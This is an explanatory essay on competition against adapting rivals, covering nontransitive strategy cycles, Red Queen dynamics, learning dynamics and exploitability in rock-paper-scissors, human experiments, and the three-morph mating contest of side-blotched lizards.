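# Competing against rivals who adapt: strategy cycles, self-optimization and robustness

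## Why a winning change can stop winning

In frequency-dependent competition, a strategy's payoff depends on how common it and its rivals are. A shop that stays open late earns well while its neighbours close at six, and earns less once they stay open too. Biologists, economists and computer scientists all study contests of this kind, in which a change that beats current rivals can lose to later ones. Sometimes strategies beat one another in a circle, so no strategy is best and one that used to lose can win again.

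Two questions depend on this. Does an agent that keeps changing itself to score better against its present rivals (self-optimization) end up hurting itself? And would it do better with a strategy that is merely decent against everybody? Both questions also apply to agents that don't plan, such as a lineage of bacteria that natural selection adapts to beat its present rivals.

### When success uses itself up

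A strategy's payoff is how well it does, measured in wins, money or whatever else the contest is about. In biology the payoff is fitness, which biologists usually measure by counting surviving offspring.

In a hypothetical flock of 100 birds, some search for seeds and the rest steal from them. Each searcher finds 10 seeds, eats 4 and loses 6 to the thieves, who share the stolen seeds equally. With 30 thieves, the 70 searchers lose 420 seeds and each thief gets 14, so a searcher would do better as a thief. With 60 thieves, only 240 seeds are stolen and each thief gets 4, the same as a searcher. With 80, each thief gets 1.5, so searching is better. Stealing loses its advantage because more birds do it, even though the searchers never learn to guard their food. This is negative frequency dependence, in which a strategy's payoff falls as the strategy becomes more common.

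With positive frequency dependence, by contrast, a strategy does better the more common it is, so an established strategy tends to keep winning and a new one has trouble getting started. Suppose the birds in a valley have to eat 20 foul-tasting red insects before they learn to avoid red ones. If there are 1,000 red insects, each has a 2% risk of being eaten before the birds learn, but if there are only 40, the risk is 50%. A new yellow type that tasted just as bad would start out rare, and the birds might well eat all of them before learning to avoid yellow.

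### Ladders and circles

An advantage can also disappear when a rival starts using a strategy that counters it. How much damage this does depends on how the strategies perform against one another.

In transitive competition, strategies can be ranked, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) write f(A, B) for what A wins from B, and call a game monotonic when f(A, B) > 0 and f(B, C) > 0 always imply f(A, C) > 0. A new strategy that beats the champion of such a game is real progress, because it also beats everything the champion beat.

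In a nontransitive cycle, each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. The rules of that game specify the cycle, but cycles also arise where no rule specifies them. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) gives an example with three dice, each carrying three numbers twice: 2, 4 and 9 on die A; 1, 6 and 8 on die B; and 3, 5 and 7 on die C. The higher throw wins. All three dice average 5, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine. The best die to choose therefore depends on which die the other player has picked. Male side-blotched lizards compete for mates in a similar cycle.

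Most real contests have a fairly consistent ranking with some cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) counts triads of two players and a common opponent, and finds that 12.37% are cycles in the men's game and 13.87% in the women's. If results were random, 25% would be cycles, so tennis is much more orderly than chance. Some of the observed cycles are probably luck, given how rarely two professionals play each other.

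Czarnecki and colleagues picture such games as a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and the width at each height for the amount of cycling among strategies of that skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards the best play. They prove that Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. In the proof, each player uses half the board as a code to announce its strategy, then looks up the pairing in a table and plays to win or lose as the table prescribes. The strategies in this cycle are weak, and people don't play this way. The evidence that cycling shrinks at high skill is empirical. It comes from roughly 1,000 sampled computer players per game, with Go reduced to a 3×3 board, so the narrowing is a reasonable hypothesis about strong play but isn't guaranteed.

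Another experiment started with a pool of the weakest strategies in a game. At each step, the oldest member was replaced by the weakest strategy that still beat the pool on average, so every step was a winning change. In the real games, small pools kept cycling through strategies, but above a critical pool size almost every run climbed to the strongest ones. In the "Elo game", a pure ladder, a pool of one was enough, so a program could have improved by self-play, meaning practice against itself or its earlier versions. In the purely cyclic "disc game", the same rule led to no improvement at any pool size.

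### Specialists, generalists and exploitability

A specialist does very well against a few opponents and badly against others, while a generalist does acceptably against many, including some it has never faced.

Poker between language models gives a clean example of both. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had ten models from a February 2026 line-up play one another, 20,000 hands to a pairing. GPT-5.2 had the better of all nine opponents, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each. Grok 4 came third on chips and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most lopsided result of the tournament, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Its place in the table came from large margins against opponents that suited it. Take those opponents away and Grok 4 would look much more ordinary. GPT-5 mini finished last by a long way and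 still won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. (That upset makes a cycle only if Gemini 3 Pro beats one of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini.)

A strategy's score against nine known opponents can overstate its strength, because the best counter to it may not be among them. Exploitability is a stricter measure of how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors with each win worth one point, a player who always shows rock loses a full point per round to one who always shows paper. A player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses a quarter of a point per round on average to the same opponent. A player who picks each at random a third of the time loses nothing on average to anybody. If both players do that, neither can gain by changing alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

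The random player is as robust as a player can be, but it only breaks even on average, even against someone who always shows rock. A player who always chose paper would beat that opponent every round. Low exploitability protects a player against the strongest opponent, but the player wins less than it could against weak ones.

### The Red Queen

In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen built a theory of extinction out of adapting rivals. The fossil record seemed to show that a species' risk of dying out does not depend on how long it has already existed. Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, later restated the finding with its limits: the risk is constant within a group of ecologically similar species, and differs from group to group. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, gives the formula. If N₀ species start out together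 and λ is the extinction rate, the number left after time t is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

and half of them are gone after (ln 2)/λ. At a rate of 0.1 per million years that takes about seven million years, and half of the remainder goes in the next seven.

Van Valen argued that a species with ten million years of improvement behind it is no safer than a newcomer because its world consists largely of other species, which improve as well. He treated the contest as zero-sum, so that one species' gain is a loss to the others and none pulls ahead for good. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) quotes his line that "no species can ever win and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers". The name of his Red Queen hypothesis comes from the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

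The risk of extinction appears constant in some groups but not in others. Žliobaitė plotted the survival of fossil species in the six largest orders of mammals and got the straight lines (on a logarithmic scale) that a constant rate produces. But Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues, in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, found that over the past 145 million years young species of shark and ray were more likely to die out than older ones, especially if they were under four million years old. This is stronger evidence against the law than against its explanation. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, points out that young species could be more fragile even if rivals were constantly adapting to one another, for instance because young species occupy less ground. Similarly, a straight line on a survival plot does not prove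 that rivals caused the extinctions. Solé mentions the "Court Jester" view, in which unpredictable changes in the physical environment drive most extinction and the Red Queen matters mainly over short periods.

The broader idea of Red Queen dynamics has lasted. Rivals continually adapt to one another, and each must keep changing to hold its relative position. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three modes of these dynamics, and an old strategy comes back into favour in only some of them.

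In the fluctuating mode, a parasite has to match its host, roughly as a key fits a lock, and a few genes determine the match. Parasites that match the most common host type thrive, so that type declines and a rarer one takes over. The parasites then adapt to the new type after a delay. This is negative frequency dependence with a time lag. Old types do return in this mode, because they never completely disappeared from the population.

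In the escalating mode, a stronger trait beats a weaker one. Newts evolve more toxin, and the garter snakes that eat them evolve more resistance. An older, weaker dose remains at a disadvantage while the escalation continues. It becomes advantageous again only if the extreme traits are so burdensome that both species evolve weaker ones, and biologists have much less evidence of this reversal than of the build-up. The escalation can also settle at a stable level or end with one species extinct.

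In the chasing mode, the victim escapes by changing into something new and the exploiter follows, as with the cones of lodgepole pines and the bills of the crossbills that eat their seeds. The victim can change in many directions. New variants spread through the population and replace the old ones, so no copies of an abandoned form remain to bring it back. There is also no particular reason for that form to become advantageous again, though a long chase might pass near the same place twice.

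These modes work best between enemies who cannot get away from each other, as direct competitors often can. Van Valen put competitors in the same framework as predators and parasites, but Brockhurst and colleagues argue that competitors tend to evolve apart, which weakens the contest between them until it drives little further change.

### Three claims that people run together

"It takes all your running to stay in place" is not an argument against running, though it can sound like one when readers treat three separate claims as a single claim.

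One claim is that the change is self-defeating in the strict sense, meaning that it leaves whoever changed worse off than if they had not. A plausible case is the "Suicide King", one of the offshoots of Van Valen's idea that Solé lists, in which parasites' maladaptive coevolution can drive their own hosts extinct.

A different claim is that everybody changes and nobody gains. This is collectively wasteful, but each party may still be right to change. Suppose two rivals can each spend 3 units of resources on a change that takes 4 units from the other. If only one changes, it gains 1 and the other loses 4. If both change, the 4s cancel and each loses 3. Both would be better off if neither changed. But once one has changed, the other loses 4 by holding out and only 3 by changing too, so the change is not self-defeating for either. The Red Queen hypothesis, taken literally, describes this situation.

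Changing targets favour generalists only under conditions that are usually left unstated. A player might face any of three opponents. A specialist gains 6 points against one of them and loses 3 against each of the others, while a generalist gains 1 against all three. If the opponents take equal turns, the specialist averages 0 and the generalist does better. But if the specialist can retool before each turn, losing 2 points each time, it nets 4 per turn. It stays ahead of the generalist as long as retooling takes away less than 5 points. If it always retools one turn too late, it loses 3 points to the opponent and another 2 to retooling. Whether changing targets favour the generalist therefore depends on how fast the specialist can follow them and how many points it loses by retooling. Parasites in the fluctuating mode are serial specialists of this kind. Specialising makes them less effective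 elsewhere, and Brockhurst and colleagues cite wide evidence that parasites infect local hosts better than hosts from other places.

### Gain, duration and cost

A rough sum keeps these claims apart:

net result = (gain per period × periods before rivals respond) − cost of the change − any new weakness

Suppose a change costs 12 and gains 4 per period until rivals respond, leaving aside for now any new weaknesses it creates. If rivals take five periods to respond, the change nets 4 × 5 − 12 = +8. If they take two, it nets 4 × 2 − 12 = −4, even though it is just as strong against present rivals.

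That sum should be compared with the result of standing still, which may also be a loss because rivals may improve in the meantime. If their improvements would reduce an unchanged strategy's payoff by 3 per period, standing still nets −6 over the two periods in which the change nets −4. The competitor that changed is worse off than before but better off than if it had done nothing, so the change was not self-defeating. The easier comparison, with the strategy's own past, would wrongly suggest that it was. The slower party also doesn't always do worse. Solé describes a "Red King" effect between species that benefit each other, in which the slower-evolving species is likely to take the larger share of the benefit.

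A new weakness is the hardest entry to fill in, because it may do no harm until a rival finds it. If the change that netted +8 also opens a gap that later loses 10, the total drops to −2. Whether that loss counts depends on how far ahead the sum runs. Similarly, Van Valen wrote in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* that selection, on any single time scale, maximizes the energy that a population or species can expect to have for expanding, and that this maximum is local. A firm can at least try to guess how long its rivals will take to respond, but under natural selection a variant that is advantageous this season spreads whether the response is two generations away or two thousand.

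## Learners who adjust to each other in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game in which every winning change has a counter. Suppose a win is worth w points, a loss costs l points and a tie is worth nothing. The player who picks the row then receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −l | w |
| **Paper** | w | 0 | −l |
| **Scissors** | −l | w | 0 |

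Whether constant adjustment settles down in this game depends on the sizes of w and l, and on how the players adjust.

### A population that copies what works

Take a large population in which each member always plays the same move, and let r, p and s be the shares playing rock, paper and scissors. A rock player who meets opponents at random earns ws − lp on average. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection in such a population, makes a share grow in proportion to its lead over the average:

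dr/dt = r × (rock's payoff − average payoff)

Paper and scissors follow the same rule. The equation fits animals whose offspring inherit their strategy. Zhou (2016) notes in *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* that it is also a simple model of people who copy successful strategies.

Start with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and let w = 2 and l = 1. Rock earns 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, paper earns 0.75 and scissors earns 0, for an average of 0.3125. Paper's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.3125) ≈ 0.11 per unit of time, while rock shrinks at 0.03 and scissors at 0.08. Carrying the calculation forward, with two other sets of payoffs beside it, gives these percentages of rock, paper and scissors (rounded):

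| Time | w = 2, l = 1 | w = 1, l = 1 | w = 1, l = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 25 / 25 |
| 1 | 42 / 37 / 21 | 47 / 33 / 20 | 46 / 37 / 17 |
| 2 | 31 / 44 / 24 | 39 / 41 / 19 | 30 / 53 / 17 |
| 3 | 26 / 42 / 32 | 31 / 48 / 21 | 16 / 58 / 26 |

In every column paper replaces rock, and then scissors starts to gain on paper. What differs is how lopsided the population gets on the way round. The product r × p × s is a handy measure of this, because it peaks at 1/27 when the shares are equal and falls to zero when any move disappears. Working through the replicator equation, the product grows at the proportional rate

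(w − l) × (1 − 3(rp + ps + sr))

The second bracket is zero at equal thirds and positive everywhere else, so the sign of w − l determines the outcome. If w > l, the population spirals in to equal thirds. If w = l, it circles forever at the same distance. If w < l, it spirals outward. Near equal thirds, each circuit cuts the population's distance from that point by about 70% when w = 2 and l = 1, and more than triples it when w = 1 and l = 2.

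Zhou's explanation starts from the fact that members of a group that favours one move tie with each other more than a third of the time. When w > l, a win and a loss together are worth more than two ties, so the extra ties hold the group back and the population returns to an equal mix of the three moves. When w < l, two ties are worth more, so the group grows and the population spirals away from the equal mix. As the spiral widens, almost everybody plays the same move for longer and longer, with quick switches in between. In a finite population two of the three moves eventually die out, though toxin-making bacteria that fight only their near neighbours can avoid this.

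Surprisingly, the outward spiral raises the population's average payoff, so the unstable population does better than it would at equilibrium. The average payoff is (w − l)(rp + ps + sr). For w = 1 and l = 2, this is −1/3 at the equilibrium, where each move has a one-third share, and it rises towards zero as the population concentrates on one move.

### Countering the last move

Two players who adjust to each other can be much cleverer or much sillier than a population. The most aggressive adjustment is to play whatever beats the opponent's last move, but an opponent who anticipates this can win every round after the first. If the opponent opens with rock, the adjusting player plays paper next and loses to scissors. The adjusting player then plays rock and loses to paper, then plays scissors and loses to rock, and the cycle repeats.

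A proof that HackerNoon reposted in *strategies to exploit myopic and gamblers fallacy opponents* shows that the exploiter can win without knowing the rules beforehand. The exploiter records how the opponent answers each of the n available moves and wins every round from n + 2 onward, which is the fifth round in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent's self-optimization is strictly self-defeating because it loses a point a round, whereas random moves would have broken even.

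### Smaller adjustments still drift outward

Multiplicative-weights learning is more cautious. After each round the learner asks what every move would have earned on average against the opponent's current mix, and updates each probability by

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × payoff)

where η is the step size and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, sets this rule beside the replicator equation, of which it is the step-by-step version. One might expect two such learners with w = l = 1 to circle equal thirds at a constant distance, as the population does.

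*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that when players learn by multiplicative weights update and the game's equilibrium uses every move, play shifts away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some move has a probability of zero. The result also holds when learners have different step sizes, when step sizes shrink over time, and for other learning rules from the same family.

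In rock-paper-scissors the reason takes only a few lines. Let both learners start at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The three moves earn 0, 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero, so the factors e^(η × payoff) multiply to exactly 1 and leave the product r × p × s unchanged. But the new weights now add up to more than 1, because the exponential function adds more to a winning move than it takes from a losing one. Rescaling them shrinks all three, and the product falls. The same thing happens at every step until the payoffs are all equal, which in this example means equal thirds. (If the two learners start from different mixes, one of them may move inward for a while, but the product for both together still falls.)

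This happens more slowly with smaller steps. With η = 1, the mix moves to about 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors, and the product drops by 4.6% in one step. With η = 0.1, it drops by only 0.05%. The drift per step is roughly proportional to η². A learner with a tenth of the step size needs ten times as many steps to complete a circuit, so its drift per circuit is about a tenth as large. Cheung's bounds on the drift depend on the step size and on how much the payoffs of the moves differ, and they show that the drift continues at any fixed step size.

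Cheung shows that in two-player games with a single equilibrium that uses every move, at least two of the move probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover, if the step size is small enough. While those probabilities are near zero, a learner is nearly as predictable as someone who always plays rock. Two learners that start from the same mix gain nothing from each other, but an outsider who could see their current mix would easily beat either of them.

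### Why the average behaves better

Textbooks nevertheless describe these learners as converging to equilibrium, which is true in a sense. The usual argument uses regret, the difference between what the best single move would have earned and what the learner earned over the same rounds.

Suppose each learner's regret averages at most δ per round, and the first earned an average of v per round while the second earned −v. Then no single move would have earned the first more than v + δ per round against the second's average mix, or the second more than −v + δ against the first's. If both players used their average mixes, the gains each could make by switching alone would therefore add up to at most (v + δ) + (−v + δ) = 2δ. As regret per round shrinks to zero, the average mixes approach equilibrium, even while actual play swings more and more widely around it.

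Multiplicative weights can bring regret per round down to about 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The classic guarantee assumes that the learner knows T and tunes its step size to it. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows the same rate with a fixed step size for gradient descent, a related rule that adds to probabilities instead of multiplying them. The result covers games in which each player has two moves, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

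The proof uses the outward spiral. Each circuit adds a bounded amount of regret and pushes the learners' running payoff totals out by a roughly constant distance. Wider circuits take proportionally longer, so T rounds contain only about √T circuits and produce about √T total regret. For example, 10,000 rounds contain about 100 circuits. Eventually, at least one of the two players plays a single move with certainty in every round, but the average of their strategies over time still approaches the exact equilibrium.

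The average strategy is useful only to a player who stores it and plays it. If a learner swings between nearly all rock and nearly all paper, opponents can exploit its current strategy, whatever its average over time. Some training methods therefore keep old versions of the learner as opponents, as AlphaStar's league did with a form of fictitious self-play.

### Getting play itself to settle

One remedy is to anticipate. An optimistic learner replaces the latest payoff in the update with

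2 × latest payoff − previous payoff

which amounts to assuming that the last change will repeat itself. If paper's payoff has just slipped from 0.4 to 0.25, the learner treats it as 0.1 and starts to leave paper before paper becomes a bad move. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that with this correction to multiplicative weights the actual play converges, and not just its average.

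Optimistic multiplicative weights converges more slowly when the equilibrium includes a rarely played move. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) ran the method for 1,500 rounds on two games with two moves each, both with a step size of 0.2. It was far slower when the equilibrium was 90/10 than when it was 50/50. They also proved that if the equilibrium's rarest move has probability δ, the distance to equilibrium after T rounds shrinks roughly like e^(−cT), with c about e^(−1/δ). Leaving other constants aside, c is 0.05 for rock-paper-scissors with equal payoffs, where each move has probability 1/3, and 0.00005 when the rarest move has probability 10%, which makes convergence about a thousand times slower.

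A second remedy, regularization, adds a small reward for playing randomly. This pulls play inward, much as w > l does in a population. In a symmetric game the pull is towards the equilibrium, but in a lopsided one the learner settles slightly away from it. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) raises this as a problem for training language models on human preferences, which can also be cyclic, and shows that optimistic updates reach the original equilibrium if it gives every option some weight.

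A learner in rock-paper-scissors becomes predictable if it reacts only to what just worked. It can avoid this and still adjust by making a modest correction for where the opponent's strategy is heading, at least when both players do so.

### What it costs to be unbeatable

Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper gains an average of 0.25 points a round (with wins and losses again worth one point). A player who plays each move a third of the time misses that gain, but always playing paper would lose one point a round if the opponent switched to always playing scissors.

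Strategies in between offer a better trade-off. A player could keep rock at a third and move 10 percentage points from scissors to paper. This mix earns 0.05 a round from the rock-heavy opponent and loses at most 0.1 a round on average against any opponent. It collects a fifth of the available profit with a tenth of the risk. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy of this kind ε-safe, where ε is the most the player is willing to lose compared with playing safe. They introduced the idea because many programs that model their opponent can do arbitrarily badly against one who doesn't fit any model.

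Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, start from how much the player trusts the model. Their restricted Nash response assumes that with probability q the opponent plays as the model predicts, and with probability 1 − q the opponent is free to play the best possible counter. The player, who can't tell which is the case, computes the equilibrium of that combined game. For the rock-heavy opponent the answer comes in three stages:

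| Trust in the model (q) | Best mix of rock / paper / scissors | Profit if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Somebody who is only 60% sure of the opponent's habit should ignore it. Acting on a habit takes more confidence than most people would guess, and a short record rarely provides enough. An opponent who plays at random shows rock in ten or more of 20 rounds about 9% of the time. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of strategies that probably contains the opponent's real one, and exploits the opponent only as observations accumulate. Its first test was repeated rock-paper-scissors, and a later one had a robot preparing to return table-tennis serves. Neither this method nor a confidence threshold helps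 much against an opponent who deliberately shows rock for an hour to create a false habit.

A stricter standard allows exploitation only when it carries no risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation, which is what perfect play would secure. In plain rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, and nobody can exploit safely, because the first departure from equal thirds could meet its counter and the player would have no earlier gains to cover the loss. Winnings from lucky rounds don't count, because unlucky rounds balance them. Ganzfried and Sandholm found that whether safe departures exist in repeated games depends on whether the opponent makes mistakes that lose value even against equilibrium play. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an opponent who played it against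 equal thirds would lose a point, and the player could then risk up to one point on exploitation.

Equal thirds has another drawback when a win gains more than a loss takes away, because the players then share an interest in avoiding ties. With w = 7 and l = 1, two players who choose at random earn an average of 2 points a round each. Zhou describes a strategy that earns both players an average of 3, in which one chooses at random between rock and scissors and the other does best in the long run by always playing paper. If the second player switches to rock, it averages 3.5 points for that round, but the first player responds with equal thirds in the next, which lowers the second player's average over the two rounds to 2.75. The first player still takes a risk, because it loses an average of half a point in the round when the other deviates.

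### What people do

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013), Cason, Friedman and Hopkins tested the theory on groups of eight students who could see how the whole population's choices were changing. Each student played against the average of the other seven in 180-second periods, while a coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mix would currently earn. There were 11 sessions of 25 periods, and students took home about $25.

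All the games had the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, with a payoff of 48, but they differed in stability. When payoffs are unequal, a game is stable if the product of the wins is greater than the product of the losses, both measured from the payoff for a tie. In the stable game, the wins were 60, 60 and 30 and the losses were 12, 12 and 6. The unstable game had the wins and losses swapped. In a second unstable game, the circle ran in the opposite direction.

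When students could adjust continuously but gradually, taking ten seconds to switch from one pure move to another, the groups' play cycled clearly, often about ten times in a period. The cycles changed direction in the reversed game, as expected, and were wider in the unstable games. In the stable game, theory predicted that the cycles would die out, but they only shrank. Even in later periods, the groups stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium, on a scale where the distance from all rock to all paper is 1.4.

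Cason and colleagues suggest that step size is part of the explanation. If players adjust in large enough jumps, cycles can persist even with stable payoffs, just as learners with a large η drift faster. Across the four ways of adjusting that they studied, from gradual to all at once, the width of the cycles corresponded closely to the size of the jumps.

Average payoffs were also higher in the unstable games (48.8 to 50.7) than in the stable game (47.6 to 48.0). The students earned slightly more by cycling than they would have at the equilibrium, for the same reason as in the population model. When a group bunches up on one move, its members tie often, and a tie in the unstable games was worth 60.

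Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when everybody chose at the same moment, every nine seconds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It corrects two mathematical mistakes in how they counted cycles and finds significant cycles in every treatment with simultaneous choices.

A larger experiment supports the comment, at least for ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students at Zhejiang University play 300 rounds each in 60 groups of six. A computer paired them at random every round and showed them only their own result and their opponent's move. A loss earned 1 point less than a tie, and a win earned 0.1, 1, 3, 8 or 99 points more than a tie, depending on the group. The theory predicts that play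 will spiral away from equal thirds when that bonus is 0.1 and return to equal thirds when it is 3, 8 or 99.

Excluding one group with the lowest reward, whose members hardly ever changed their move, the students chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium of one third each. But each group's mix of moves drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. A full cycle took 32 to 56 rounds on average, and the size of the reward made no statistically significant difference. The cycling was slightly faster in the second half, so it didn't wear off as the students gained experience.

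The cycling arose because students who had just won tended to repeat their move, while those who had just lost tended, where a win was worth at least 1 point, to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's. A model based only on students' tendencies after a win, a tie or a loss predicted average cycling speeds close to the observed ones for all five rewards. A model in which students considered only their own previous move predicted almost no cycling.

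Losers were therefore following, with some randomness, a tactic that loses every round to an observant opponent. Yet the students earned at least as much as they would have by choosing rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability. The computer's reshuffling of opponents probably helped, because with five possible opponents, a student met the same person twice in a row only a fifth of the time and so could seldom use what they had just learned about that person.

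## Side-blotched lizards and the three-way mating contest

A male side-blotched lizard (*Uta stansburiana*) gets little more than one move in his life, while students in a rock-paper-scissors experiment can change theirs every round. The lizards live in western North America, weigh 3 to 10 grams and mature in a year, and at the main study site few adults survive to a second breeding season. As a male matures, his throat turns orange, blue or yellow, and each colour goes with a different way of getting mates. Biologists call the three types morphs.

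### How each colour beats the next

Orange males are the most aggressive. They fight for large territories, take females from blue males and guard as many as six, according to The New York Times (2026). Blue males each guard one or two females on a small territory and help their blue neighbours fight off orange males. Yellow males hold no territory. They resemble receptive females, whose throats are also yellow, and mate secretly with females in other males' territories.

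Orange males beat their blue neighbours in fights and win large territories from them. Yellow males take matings from orange males because an orange male can't watch all of his large territory at once. Blue males beat yellow males because a blue male stays close to his females and usually chases intruders away.

### Six years on one outcrop

The first evidence came from Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996), whose study is the opening example in Hilbe's *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (2025). From 1990 to 1995, Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in Merced County, California. They marked each adult, recorded daily where they saw it, and mapped home ranges from the sightings. They measured a male's mating success as the number of females whose home ranges overlapped only his, plus his share of the females whose ranges overlapped those of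 several males.

Blue peaked in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. To find out whether the males' contest could explain this, Sinervo and Lively estimated how many females a male gained or lost for each neighbour of a given colour. The last column multiplies that effect by the average number of such neighbours:

| Male | Neighbour | Females per neighbour | Average number of neighbours | Total effect |
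|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Orange | −0.11 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Orange | Blue | +1.10 | 0.09 | +0.10 |
| Yellow | Orange | +0.77 | 0.46 | +0.35 |
| Orange | Yellow | −0.55 | 2.25 | −1.24 |
| Blue | Yellow | +0.25 | 0.63 | +0.16 |

All five effects are in the direction the cycle requires. They also show how an advantage shrinks as the rivals it works against become rare. In 1993 an orange male gained more than one female from each blue neighbour, but by then he had hardly any blue neighbours. In 1995 each yellow neighbour took about half a female from him, and he had more than two yellow neighbours.

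Sinervo and Lively then estimated a payoff matrix, nine numbers for how well a male of each colour does when surrounded by each colour. Each colour could spread when rare against one rival, and the other rival could displace it once it was common. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review of such models, calls the agreement with the field data only qualitative. The six years of data also cover just one cycle, and the number of females on a male's home range is only a rough proxy for his number of offspring, especially when some males mate by sneaking.

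In a later field experiment, Bleay, Comendant and Sinervo (2007) controlled which colours of male surrounded the females and counted the offspring. In all-orange surroundings, yellow males sired 53% of the hatchlings, orange males 28% and blue males 19%, according to figures in *Quantum Structure in Competing Lizard Communities* (2012).

### A longer record and three new populations

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues returned to the question in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (2017), using yearly censuses from 1990 to 2013. In 1999 the team had also released laboratory-bred young on three other outcrops, making a different colour common on each. If rivals drive the cycle, each population should move through it from its own starting point.

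The researchers searched for the payoffs that best reproduced the yearly changes under the replicator equation, with extra terms for summer heat and crowding. Their measure of success was broader than before, because it covered everything that affects how many sons reach adulthood. This is how the two sets of estimates rank the colours:

| Common colour | Earlier estimates, from offspring sired | Friedman and colleagues, from sons reaching adulthood |
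|---|---|---|
| Orange | Yellow, orange, blue | Yellow, blue, orange |
| Blue | Orange, blue, yellow | Orange, yellow, blue |
| Yellow | Blue, yellow, orange | Blue, orange, yellow |

Each row has the same winner in the older and newer estimates, which confirms the circle. But in the newer estimates every colour does worst among its own kind, as if a tie in rock-paper-scissors scored lower than a loss. Friedman and colleagues suggest that young males of the common colour may survive less well, or that females may prefer rare males.

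The change affects the length of the cycle. Under the earlier payoffs, the population's cycles should have shrunk gradually. With the newer ones, a colour that becomes common declines quickly, and the model reproduced the observed cycle of four to five years for the first time. In constant conditions, though, even a very lopsided population would stop cycling within five to eight years and settle at about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow.

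Weather and crowding keep the population from settling by moving the equilibrium from year to year, sometimes to a point where one colour is absent. The population keeps moving towards it, usually in the same direction round the circle. Since neighbouring outcrops have the same hot and cool summers, the three new populations were cycling in sync with the original one within ten generations. The lizards lend some support to both the Red Queen and the Court Jester hypotheses, because rivals determine which colour gains next and the physical environment keeps the contest from settling. The details are less certain than the circle itself, because the full model fits about 25 adjustable numbers to some 60 year-to-year changes.

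### One fixed strategy and one flexible one

All of this work assumed that a male inherits his colour through one gene with three variants. Sinervo and Lively estimated the heritability of throat colour at 0.96, where 1 means that inheritance explains all the variation. Their estimate now looks too high. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants, an orange one and a blue one, next to a gene that helps make both pigments and chemical messengers in the brain.

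All 44 orange males that Corl and colleagues tested had two copies of the orange variant, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue. They found no yellow variant anywhere in the genome. Of 20 yellow males, 16 carried the blue variant, and the other four were small and may have been passing through a yellow phase. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant turns blue if he wins a territory, and otherwise turns yellow and sneaks matings. Field biologists have seen yellow males turn blue permanently late in the season, usually when a territory became free. In 14 years of surveys, blue and yellow also tended to be common in the same years, as expected if they share a genetic basis.

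The mating contest can no longer be described as a purely inherited one between three fixed types. Orange males have only one strategy, but males that carry the blue variant can use either of two. Which one they use seems to depend on the competition they meet, though this trigger is still a hypothesis.

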